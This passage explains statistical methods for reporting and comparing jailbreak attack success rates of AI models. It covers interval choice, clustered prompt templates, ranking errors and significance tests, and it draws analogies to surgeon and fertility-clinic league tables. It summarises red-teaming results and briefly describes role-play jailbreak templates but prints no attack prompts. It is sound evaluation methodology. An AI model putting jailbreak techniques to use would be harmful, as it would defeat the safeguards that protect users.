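| o1-preview | 13 | 14% to 38% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 40% |
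| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 23% to 49% | 24% to 50% | 23% to 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 51% to 77% | 50% to 76% | 49% to 77% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 76% to 96% | 74% to 93% | 73% to 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 91% to 101% | 87% to 99% | 86% to 99.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

For the three systems with the lowest rates, the choice of method moves each end of the interval by only a point or two, and the intervals are about 25 points wide. The choice changes what a reader would conclude about Llama and R1, because R1's normal interval suggests that its true rate is known exactly, while its Wilson interval extends down to 93%, well inside Llama's range.

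The Wilson interval has better coverage than the normal interval without being wider in most cases. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is slightly narrower, at 25.7 points against 26.6. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found the same in general, except at true rates near 0% or 100%, where the normal interval is narrower, but too narrow to cover the true rate as often as it should.

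Each interval describes one system. Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the systems differ, because they can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

### When no attack succeeds

A developer whose system resists all 50 prompts may want to advertise an attack success rate of 0%. The data still allow a true rate well above zero. If the true rate is t, the chance of no successes in n independent prompts is (1 − t)^n. The largest true rate that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time solves

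(1 − t)^n = 0.05

For 50 prompts, the solution is 5.8%. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small t the logarithm of 1 − t is close to −t, so t is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 50 prompts it gives 6%.

The bound is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the equation, which raises the upper end.

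| Prompts, all unsuccessful | Rule of three | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The last column uses the Clopper–Pearson method. For 50 prompts, the Wilson interval also gives 7.1%. Both 6% and 7% are valid, but a report should specify whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided. Otherwise, a reader may compare one system's one-sided bound with another's two-sided interval.

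The same arithmetic in reverse applies to DeepSeek R1, where 50 successes in 50 attempts give a one-sided lower bound of 94% on the true rate. The attack evidently works on nearly every prompt of this kind, but the result is consistent with it failing on two or three in a hundred.

### The dispute over normal-theory error bars

Miller recommends the normal approximation as the default for tests of language models. He argues that the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation, holds for any scores with finite variance if there is "a large number of questions". He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. He also suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under every score, along with the number of questions, so readers can work out the interval.

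His approach also gives a standard error for any score, including the share of ten attempts at a prompt that succeeded, whereas the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas need results of 0 or 1. It extends to related questions and to differences between two systems.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this default for small tests (CLT stands for the central limit theorem). They simulated 80,000 tests with known true rates. They drew 100 rates evenly from 0% to 100% and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each test they calculated intervals by several methods, then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

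The normal 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time at every test size, though the gap shrank as the tests grew. At 100 questions, they contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap's coverage was also below 95%. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than intended, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in the smallest tests.

The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian interval, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the interval uses as its prior. They also tested narrower distributions, for instance one centred near 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good result doesn't depend on a prior that matches the true rates.

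The average of 92.5%, taken over all true rates, understates the problem for the systems at the top of a ranking by attack success rate. These systems draw the most attention, and their rates are near zero, where the normal interval does worst, as the system with a true rate of 3% shows.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for tests with thousands of questions, but they decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. They argue that because nobody can tell in advance how many questions are enough, a tester may as well use a method that is equally easy and no worse in large tests. Miller requires a large number of questions, and the smallest test in his examples has 164. A test of 20 to 100 prompts doesn't clearly meet that requirement, so his argument gives little reason to prefer the normal interval for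 tests that small.

Even in a large test, the number of successes matters as well as the number of prompts. With 10 successes in 1,000, the normal interval is 0.4% to 1.6% and the Wilson interval is 0.5% to 1.8%. With 360 successes in 1,000, the endpoints of the two intervals differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Prompts that come in families

Testers often build many attack prompts from a few templates. One template might tell the system to play a character without rules, with a different harmful request each time. Most prompts built on that template will succeed or fail together, depending on whether the system has learned to refuse the role-play. A hundred such prompts carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so all four intervals will be too narrow.

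Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, looked for such families in the attack prompts of Garak, a popular tool for finding weaknesses in language models. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and plotted the results. The prompts for one attack, which tries to get a system to invent software packages, fell into distinct groups. The researchers found similar dependence among the prompts for several other attacks.

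The design effect measures the loss of information. Suppose the prompts come in families of m, and let r be the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same family. If the results were independent, the variance of the total number of successes would be n × v, where v is the variance of one result. Each prompt also has m − 1 relatives, and each relative adds r × v, so the variance is n × v × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

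design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of prompts, n, by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. For 100 prompts from 10 templates with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective sample size is 100/3.7, or about 27.

| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective sample size for 100 prompts from 10 templates |
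|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |

If 40 of the 100 attacks succeed, the Wilson interval that ignores the templates is 31%–50%. Replacing 100 with 27 in the formula, while keeping the rate at 40%, widens the interval to 24%–59%.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller reports standard errors for a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the shared problems makes the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 in a reading test with many questions on each passage, but only 1.10 in another reading test. None of these are attack tests, so a tester has to estimate the correlation from their own data.

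Miller's clustered standard error does this without calculating r. It starts from the ordinary variance of the rate and adds a term for each pair of related prompts:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the results, 0 or 1, of two different prompts from the same family, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If related prompts tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. In an extreme case, attacks from four of ten templates always succeed and the rest never do. The 40% rate then has an ordinary standard error of 4.9 points and a clustered standard error of 15.5 points, the same as ten independent prompts would give.

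The method needs a fair number of families to work well, and small tests seldom have that many. Bowyer and colleagues tested it in a second simulation. They drew an overall true rate, gave each family its own rate scattered around it, and generated successes and failures from the family rates. In small tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval reached its target coverage. The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and simple Bayesian intervals, which ignore families, failed too. Only a Bayesian interval based on a clustered model had the right coverage at all test sizes.

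That model has two unknowns, the overall rate and the amount of scatter between families. The computer draws 10,000 random pairs of values from the prior and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. It then resamples the overall rates according to those weights, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resampled rates.

The simulation was a hard test for the simpler methods because its settings imply a median correlation within families of about 0.59, roughly twice the figure for the mathematics test. The simpler intervals would probably do less badly on many real prompt sets. The clustered model also had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of scatter that generated the data, though it stayed close to its target when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of overall rates.

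Llewellyn and colleagues also use a Bayesian model, but a program sorts the prompts into families by meaning, so the tester doesn't have to label them. Each family gets its own success probability with a flat prior. The automatic sorting helps when a tester is given a list of prompts without knowing how it was made. However, it assumes that similar wording leads to similar results, and two prompts that read alike can have very different success rates if one contains a phrase that the system has learned to refuse.

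Repeated attempts at one prompt also form a family. A tester who runs 50 prompts ten times each has 500 results but only 50 independent prompts, and Miller warns against calculating a standard error as if all 500 results were independent. He recommends averaging the attempts for each prompt, then calculating the standard error from the 50 averages. At temperature 0, repeated answers are nearly identical, so their correlation is close to 1 and the effective sample size is close to 50.

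Cisco's test largely avoids the problem for claims about HarmBench, because the researchers drew single prompts at random from the list. The sample can still include two similar prompts, but the draw doesn't favour prompts that belong together. For claims about harmful requests in general, any families of similar prompts within HarmBench's 400 still matter.

### Which interval to use

For one system tested on 20 to 100 unrelated prompts, the Wilson interval is the best default. It has a simple formula, needs no prior and works when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. Above 40, they find these two and the Agresti–Coull interval very similar, and prefer Agresti–Coull only because it is the easiest to present. Standard software calculates the Wilson interval in one line, so ease of calculation is no longer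 much reason to switch.

Clopper–Pearson suits cases where coverage below 95% would cause serious problems, such as a contract that requires a system's true rate to be below 10%. A Bayesian interval suits a tester who wants to state a probability for the true rate. The report should then name the prior. The normal interval is adequate with thousands of prompts and a fair number of both successes and failures. With enough prompts, it is also the practical choice when each prompt's score is an average over several attempts.

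If the prompts come from templates, the choice of interval depends on how many templates there are. With only a few, the clustered Bayesian model has the best supporting evidence. A Wilson interval with the effective sample size is a rougher substitute, because a few templates give only an imprecise estimate of the correlation between results from the same template. With hundreds of templates, Miller's clustered standard error is simpler and should work well.

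The tester should choose the interval method before seeing the results. For example, 32 of 50 attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded. The Wilson interval for that rate starts at 50.1% and the Clopper–Pearson interval at 49.2%, so a tester who chose afterwards could decide whether to report that attacks on Gemini succeed more than half the time.

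## How small samples put systems in the wrong order

Sampling error can also cause a misranking, in which the observed order of the systems differs from the order of their true attack success rates. The risk depends on the number of systems, the gaps between their true rates, and the number of prompts used to test each one.

### Identical systems spread out by chance

Suppose ten systems all have a true attack success rate of 20%, and a tester runs a separate random set of 50 prompts on each. The systems are equally safe, but their observed rates will still differ. On average, the lowest is about 12% and the highest about 29%, a gap of 17 points.

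Under the binomial distribution, a single system has six or more successes in 95.2% of tests. All ten systems do so in 0.952^10, or 61%, of tests. In the other 39%, at least one system has five successes or fewer, so its observed rate is at most 10%, half its true rate of 20%. The average lowest count is 5.9, which is the sum of the probabilities that the lowest count exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on. The equivalent sum for the highest count is 14.5.

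| Systems, all with a true rate of 20% | Average lowest rate | Average highest rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 23% | 6 points |
| 5 | 14% | 27% | 13 points |
| 10 | 12% | 29% | 17 points |
| 20 | 10% | 31% | 21 points |

Readers of a published table with attack success rates from 12% to 29% would probably conclude that the first system was more than twice as safe as the last.

The six systems in Cisco's 2025 test had attack success rates that averaged 68% and spanned 74 points. If all six had a true rate of 68%, chance alone would typically spread their results over about 17 points. Most of the spread must therefore come from real differences, but chance could easily produce the gaps between some systems ranked next to each other, such as the four points between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1.

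### Real differences can appear in reverse

Suppose System A has a true attack success rate of 20%, System B has a true rate of 30%, and each is tested on 50 separate prompts. On average, 10 attacks succeed against A, with a variance of 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8, and 15 succeed against B, with a variance of 50 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 10.5. The samples are independent, so the variances add, and the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of √18.5, or about 4.3. The expected difference of 5 is only slightly larger. More attacks succeed against A, the safer system, than against B in about 10% of tests, and the counts are equal in about 5%.

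| True rate of A | True rate of B | A looks worse | A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 36% | 9% |
| 20% | 25% | 24% | 8% |
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 1% | 1% |

The more systems a ranking includes, the more likely it is that at least one pair will be in the wrong order. Suppose one system has a true attack success rate of 20% and nine rivals all have 30%. Each rival has only a 10% chance of showing a lower rate than the safest system in testing. With nine rivals, though, the safest system comes first on its own in 49% of tests and ties for first in another 12%. In the remaining 39%, at least one rival has a lower observed rate.

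Actual comparisons often include systems this close together. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models on 250 prompts each, five times as many as Cisco used. Even without a correction for the number of pairs, only 14 of the 21 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, so the order within the other seven pairs is uncertain.

### Small denominators at both ends of the table

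The systems in a ranking may also have been tested on different numbers of prompts, for example when someone combines results from several reports. At a true attack success rate of 15%, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/20), or 8.0 points, with 20 prompts and 3.6 points with 100. A system tested on 20 prompts is therefore much more likely to get a very high or very low rate than one tested on 100.

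| Observed rate when the true rate is 15% | Probability with 20 prompts | Probability with 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or lower | 18% | 0.2% |
| 30% or higher | 7% | 0.01% |

If ten systems all had a true attack success rate of 15% and each faced 20 prompts, at least one would have a measured rate of 5% or lower in about 85% of tests. With 100 prompts each, that would happen in 1.5% of tests.

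*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) gives a well-known example from public health. The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, but so are the counties with the highest rates, and the two groups are often neighbors. Small populations cause both extremes. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths has one of the lowest rates, and a single death gives it one of the highest. Rates in the small counties range from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while the largest counties all have rates of about 5. Wainer also found that small schools were over-represented at both ends of Pennsylvania's test results.

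Systems given the same prompts can also end up with different denominators, because they don't always respond. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested ten small open models on 73 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Some models sometimes returned nothing. Jaiswal and colleagues counted a missing response as a refusal when the model's safety mechanisms caused it, but another tester might drop those prompts and divide by a smaller number.

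How the tester counts blank responses can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose System A responds to 60 of 73 prompts, with nine successful attacks, and System B responds to 40 of the same 73, with seven. If the tester drops the blank responses, A looks safer, at 15.0% against 17.5%. If the tester counts them as refusals, B looks safer, at 9.6% against 12.3%. The tester needs to record the cause of each blank response, because one from a safety filter can reasonably be counted as a refusal, but one from a timeout is not evidence about safety.

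### Why the top system's rate tends to rise on a retest

If a tester picks a system in advance, its observed rate is an unbiased estimate of its true rate, because the errors average out to zero over repeated tests. This no longer holds when the tester picks the system with the lowest observed rate. A system can come first because its true rate is low, because it happened to get prompts it handles well, or both, so choosing the lowest rate favours lucky systems.

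If ten systems all have a true attack success rate of 20%, the winner's observed rate averages 11.7%, which is 8.3 points too low. A retest on new prompts removes the selection effect, so the winner's expected rate returns to 20%. The last-place system's expected rate improves from 29% to 20%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens even though none of the systems has changed.

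The retest has to use new prompts, because on the old ones the winner would benefit from the same lucky selection again.

Selection also affects rankings of systems whose true rates differ. In the example with one system at 20% and nine at 30%, the lowest observed rate averages 17.6%. If the tester breaks ties at random, the safest system ranks first only about 54% of the time, so the true rate of the first-place system averages 24.6%. On a retest, that system's attack success rate would rise by about seven points on average.

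For systems with equal true rates and separate prompts, the average bias is roughly a multiple of the standard error:

| Number of systems | Average bias of the lowest rate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

This bias is largest when the systems have equal true attack success rates, and it almost disappears when one system is so far ahead that luck could not change which one ranks first.

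A 95% confidence interval doesn't account for picking the best of several systems either. With 50 prompts and a true attack success rate of 20%, the Wilson interval lies entirely below the true rate when four or fewer attacks succeed. This happens in about 2% of tests of a single system. Among ten identical systems, it happens to the one with the lowest measured rate 17% of the time, so the winner's interval, which gets the most attention, contains the true rate only 83% of the time.

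*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect, known from auctions as the winner's curse, in public tests of language models. Higher scores are better in these tests, so selection inflates the winner's score. Xu and colleagues split each test's tasks in half in 200 different ways, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. The error in the winner's score averaged 2.38 percentage points.

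They also propose a correction that estimates the bias from the test results themselves:

1. Draw a random sample of m tasks from the N in the test, with replacement, where m is smaller than N.
2. Rank the models on that sample.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all N tasks from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat many times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a sample of m tasks has more sampling error than the full test.

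Subtracting the result from the winner's score reduced the average error in the split tests from 2.38 to 0.73 points. For attack success rates, the tester would pick the lowest rate in each sample, and the correction would raise the winner's rate. The proof that the correction works applies as the number of tasks grows large, so it offers less assurance for a test with 50 prompts.

Even large tests have some bias. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

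Regression to the mean can also make an update look more effective than it is. If a developer's system finishes last and the updated version scores better on new prompts, some of the improvement would probably have happened without the update. Running the old and new versions on the same new prompts would give a fairer estimate of the update's effect.

### Heart surgeons in New York

League tables of surgeons have the same weaknesses. New York State publishes death rates after coronary bypass surgery and names surgeons who performed more than 200 of these operations in one hospital during the period covered. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) analysed 17 of the 87 surgeons named in the table for 1990–1992.

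The state adjusted the rates because some surgeons operate on sicker patients. It divided each surgeon's observed death rate by the rate expected for that surgeon's patients, then multiplied the result by the state average of 2.99%. The surgeon in first place had an observed rate of 0.82% and an expected rate of 2.36%, so the adjusted rate was 0.82/2.36 × 2.99%, or 1.04%.

| Place among the 17 | Operations | Deaths | Adjusted death rate | 95% interval |
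|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 613 | 5 | 1.04% | 0.33% to 2.42% |
| 2 | 284 | 6 | 1.54% | 0.56% to 3.34% |
| 15 | 478 | 19 | 5.02% | 3.02% to 7.83% |
| 16 | 636 | 33 | 5.14% | 3.54% to 7.22% |
| 17 | 222 | 13 | 5.45% | 2.90% to 9.32% |

Only three of the 17 surgeons differed significantly from the state average. The surgeon in first place was below it, and those in 15th and 16th were above it. The surgeon in last place had the highest adjusted rate but the fewest operations, so the interval was wide enough to include the state average of 2.99%. Under a multilevel model, which pulls extreme rates towards the average, only one surgeon's interval excluded the state average.

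The ranks were even less certain than the rates. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter calculated rank intervals, they could confidently place only five of the 17 surgeons in the upper or lower half of the list. Each surgeon had performed at least 222 operations, more than four times the number of prompts per system in Cisco's test. But deaths were rare, so most of the rates were based on fewer than 20 deaths.

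Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that 46% of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other in one year. If the order had been random each year, about 50% would have moved. Green and Wintfeld saw this as a reason to doubt the state's adjustment for patients' illness. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reply that this much movement is unavoidable when a table ranks people whose performance is broadly similar. The figure alone can't show who is right, because poor adjustment and small samples would both make surgeons change places.

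The rankings did contain some useful information. Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, found that patients who chose a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose from the bottom quarter. This comparison leaves out the middle of the list, where small changes in a rate can move a surgeon many places. The surgeons' results also covered three years at a time, according to MDedge, so each rate was based on more operations. A table can therefore separate strong groups from weak ones even if most of its individual ranks are unreliable.

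Jha and Epstein also found that the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Some of them may simply have been unlucky. The surgeon ranked 87th in the 1993 table told the *New York Times* that he wanted the next person at the bottom of the list "not to panic".

### Fertility clinics in Britain and Israel

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) clinics usually record more successes than heart surgeons record deaths. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, studied 52 British clinics that carried out 25,730 treatments between April 1994 and March 1995. Overall, 14.5% of treatments led to a live birth. The clinics' rates, adjusted for factors such as patients' ages, ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%.

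Eighteen clinics differed significantly from the national average, eight below it and ten above. Marshall and Spiegelhalter could confidently place all 18 in the top or bottom half, but only one in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter.

| Clinic | Treatments | Live birth rate | What the rank interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College Hospital | 1,453 | 8.6% | Confidently in the bottom quarter |
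| Southmead General | 82 | 21.5% | Not confidently in the top half |
| Bourne Hall | 1,315 | 14.1% | Anywhere from 15th to 36th from the bottom |
| Newham General | 68 | 13.0% | Anywhere from 3rd from the bottom to 3rd from the top |

Southmead had the sixth-highest rate of the 52 clinics. King's was the only clinic that could confidently be placed in the bottom quarter, although some clinics with fewer treatments had lower rates. A large number of treatments doesn't always give a precise rank. Bourne Hall had more than a thousand, but so many clinics had rates close to 14% that its rank interval still covered 22 places.

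Marshall and Spiegelhalter also compared two successive years for the 47 clinics that appeared in both reports. Only five clinics' live birth rates changed significantly. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places when its rate dropped by 4.2 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. The order was still fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two years' ranks. If the rates roughly follow a normal distribution, that correlation implies that about 27% of clinics moved from one half of the ranking to the other, far fewer than the 46% of surgeons who did.

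The *British Medical Journal* identified a clinic in Norwich as the worst performer of 1993–94 because it had no live births from only 22 treatments. A clinic with a true live birth rate of 14.5% would have no births in 22 treatments about 3% of the time. Similarly, an AI system with no successful attacks on 22 prompts would rank first for resisting attacks.

Figures from Maccabi, an Israeli health provider, show what regression to the mean can look like. *In Vitro fertilization (IVF) treatments in Maccabi Healthcare Services 2007-2014* lists eleven medical centres that gave at least 100 treatments a year. The table shows the top four centres of 2011, the bottom two and the two largest.

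| Centre | Treatments in 2011 | Success rate in 2011 | Place in 2011 | Success rate in 2012 | Place in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 161 | 24.8% | 1 | 22.4% | 2 |
| F | 223 | 22.0% | 2 | 16.9% | 5 |
| K | 170 | 21.8% | 3 | 14.8% | 7 |
| G | 120 | 20.0% | 4 | 22.9% | 1 |
| D | 1,958 | 19.8% | 5 | 18.7% | 3 |
| E | 3,908 | 12.8% | 8 | 14.6% | 8 |
| B | 561 | 7.1% | 10 | 10.5% | 11 |
| J | 303 | 5.9% | 11 | 10.7% | 10 |

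The four smallest centres took the top four places in 2011. Their combined success rate then fell from 22.3% to 18.5%, while the combined rate of the bottom two rose from 6.7% to 10.6%. The rates at the two largest centres changed by less than two percentage points. Chance would produce this pattern, but the rates are not adjusted for patients' ages or health, so changes in the patients may have contributed. Centres B and J may also have improved. The four small centres still remained above the overall rate of 15.4%, so luck probably doesn't fully explain their high places in 2011.

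### Where the comparison with surgeons breaks down

The arithmetic is the same for deaths, births and successful attacks. The main difference is that surgeons operate on different patients, while a tester can give every AI system the same prompts. A surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more deaths, and statistical adjustment can correct for this only as far as hospital records show how ill the patients were. AI systems tested on the same prompts need no such adjustment.

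Testing every system on the same prompts also makes misranking less likely. If the tester happens to draw unusually effective prompts, every system's rate tends to rise, so the order is less affected. Suppose every prompt that works on System A, with a true rate of 20%, also works on System B, with a true rate of 30%. A can then never have more successes than B in a shared test, whereas it does in 10% of tests with separate prompts. Real systems have less overlap in which prompts work on them. If the correlation between the two systems' results on the same prompt is 0.5, A has more successes than B in 3% to 4% of tests. The same correlation among the ten identical systems would reduce the average gap between the lowest and highest rates from 17 points to about 12.

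Adjusting for illness also gives hospitals an incentive to make patients look sicker on paper. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter note that the reported share of New York patients with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991, after the state began its programme. Testing AI systems on a shared set of prompts leaves no such adjustment to manipulate, but if the prompts are already public, a developer can tune a system to refuse them.

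Surgeons are easier to compare than AI systems in one respect, because a death is a clear outcome, while the success of an attack depends on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. One type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when a program judged the responses by searching for keywords, and 2.7% when an AI judged them by following scoring instructions.

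AI testers also have far more control over their sample sizes than surgeons do. They can usually run more prompts on the same version of a system within days. A surgeon can't perform another 500 operations to narrow an interval, and the surgeon's skill may have changed by the time enough cases have built up.

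## Testing whether two systems differ

A gap between two systems' attack success rates may be real or due to luck with the prompts. The difference can be statistically significant even when the two 95% intervals overlap, though many readers take overlap to mean that it isn't. In Cisco's 2025 test, attacks succeeded on 43 of 50 prompts against GPT-4o and on 32 of 50 against Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Wilson intervals, 73.8% to 93.0% and 50.1% to 75.9%, overlap by about two points, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

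### Why overlap is a poor test

Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard errors of the two rates. Two normal 95% intervals are separate only if the gap between the rates is larger than both margins of error added together:

gap > 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂)

A 5% test uses the standard error of the difference. For independent samples the variances add, so the test finds a significant difference if

gap > 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

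The square of s₁ + s₂ is s₁² + s₂² + 2s₁s₂, which is larger than s₁² + s₂² whenever both standard errors are above zero. Requiring separate intervals is therefore stricter than requiring a significant test. The overlap rule in effect allows for one rate being far too high while the other is far too low, which rarely happens.

The standard errors for GPT-4o and Gemini are 4.9 and 6.8 points. Their normal intervals would stop overlapping at a gap of 22.9 points, but a gap of 16.4 is enough for the test to find a significant difference. The observed gap is 22 points, so the difference is significant even though the intervals overlap.

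When the standard errors are equal, the gap between two systems' rates must be 41% larger for their intervals to separate than for the test to find a significant difference. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) gives a rule of thumb for independent averages. Intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.01, and they can overlap by about half the length of one arm before p reaches 0.05. The Wilson intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly touch, with Claude's ending at 49.9% and Gemini's starting at 50.1%, and the p-value is 0.009.

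In *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations*, Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019) prove that if two confidence intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the matching level. They also show that the difference can be significant when the intervals do overlap. Their example compares average journey times to work, which were 24.51 minutes in Colorado and 24.11 in Michigan. The 90% intervals for the two states overlap, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes, which excludes zero.

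Researchers often misjudge what error bars show about whether two averages differ significantly. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 authors of journal articles adjusted a figure until they judged two averages to be just significantly different. Many had what the study calls "severe misconceptions" about how error bars relate to significance. Some AI testers now warn readers about comparing intervals. For example, *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* gives a Wilson interval for each model's accuracy and cautions against treating overlap as a formal comparison between models.

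### Fisher's exact test and Newcombe's interval

Fisher's exact test compares two counts without a normal approximation. GPT-4o had 43 successes in 50 responses and Gemini had 32 in 50. If the systems had the same true rate, the 75 successes would be equally likely to fall on any of the 100 responses, and GPT-4o would have 37.5 of them on average. The probability that it would have 43 or more is 0.99%. The probability of a split at least as uneven in Gemini's favour is the same, so the two-sided p-value is 0.020.

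A p-value doesn't show how large the difference between two systems might be, so a tester should also report a confidence interval for the difference. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, warn that the normal 95% interval, which is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error, performs poorly unless the samples are large.

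Newcombe's interval combines the Wilson intervals of the two systems. Let p₁ and p₂ be the observed rates, with Wilson intervals from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂. The formula, as programmed in *Newcombe hybrid score CI 2x2*, is

lower end = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper end = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The true difference is smallest when the first system's true rate is lower than observed and the second's is higher, so the lower end uses the lower arm of the first interval and the upper arm of the second. The formula squares the arms before adding them, as the direct test does with standard errors. For GPT-4o and Gemini:

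- The arms for the lower end are 86.0 − 73.8 = 12.2 points and 75.9 − 64.0 = 11.9 points, which combine to √(12.2² + 11.9²) = 17.0.
- The arms for the upper end are 93.0 − 86.0 = 7.0 points and 64.0 − 50.1 = 13.9 points, which combine to 15.6.
- The interval is therefore 22 − 17.0 to 22 + 15.6, or about 5 to 38 points.

The difference is probably real, but it could be small or very large.

Newcombe's method also works when one system has a rate of 0% or 100%. Llama 3.1 405B had 48 successes and DeepSeek R1 had 50. For this pair, the normal formula treats R1's rate as known exactly and gives an interval from −1 to 9 points, while Newcombe's method gives −4 to 13. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, Newcombe compared eleven methods, mainly on samples of 5 to 50, and found that his own had better coverage than the simple ones. Most small attack tests fall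 within that range of sample sizes. The comparison left out exact methods.

### Intervals that readers can compare by eye

Readers will compare the error bars on a chart even if advised not to. Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, therefore proposed changing the length of the bars so that checking whether two overlap shows roughly whether the means differ. They intended this for people who look up a few schools in a long list and want to compare them.

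The right length follows from the two conditions above. If each bar extends m standard errors either way, two bars separate when the gap exceeds m × (s₁ + s₂). This matches the 5% test if

m = 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)/(s₁ + s₂)

When the standard errors are equal, m is 1.96/√2, or 1.39. An interval that extends 1.39 standard errors on either side of the estimate has a confidence level of about 83%, which many researchers round to 84%. GPT-4o's 84% Wilson interval runs from 78% to 92%, and Gemini's runs from 54% to 73%. The intervals are now clearly separate, which agrees with Fisher's test.

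One way to compare two systems is to call them different if their 84% Wilson intervals don't overlap. For all 15 pairs of systems in Cisco's test, this rule gives the same verdicts as separate Fisher tests at the 5% level. Using 95% intervals instead disagrees with the Fisher tests on two pairs, GPT-4o with Gemini and GPT-4o with R1. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecological study, also found that the 84% rule works well for asymmetric intervals, though it didn't test Wilson intervals.

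The value of 1.39 is correct only when the two standard errors are equal. If one is three times the other, two systems with the same true rate will have bars that don't overlap about 8% of the time instead of 5%. When a chart shows many systems, Goldstein and Healy choose one value of m that makes the error rate correct on average over all pairs. In an example from Wright and colleagues with three states and a target error rate of 10%, the three pairs have error rates of 8.0%, 10.7% and 11.9%.

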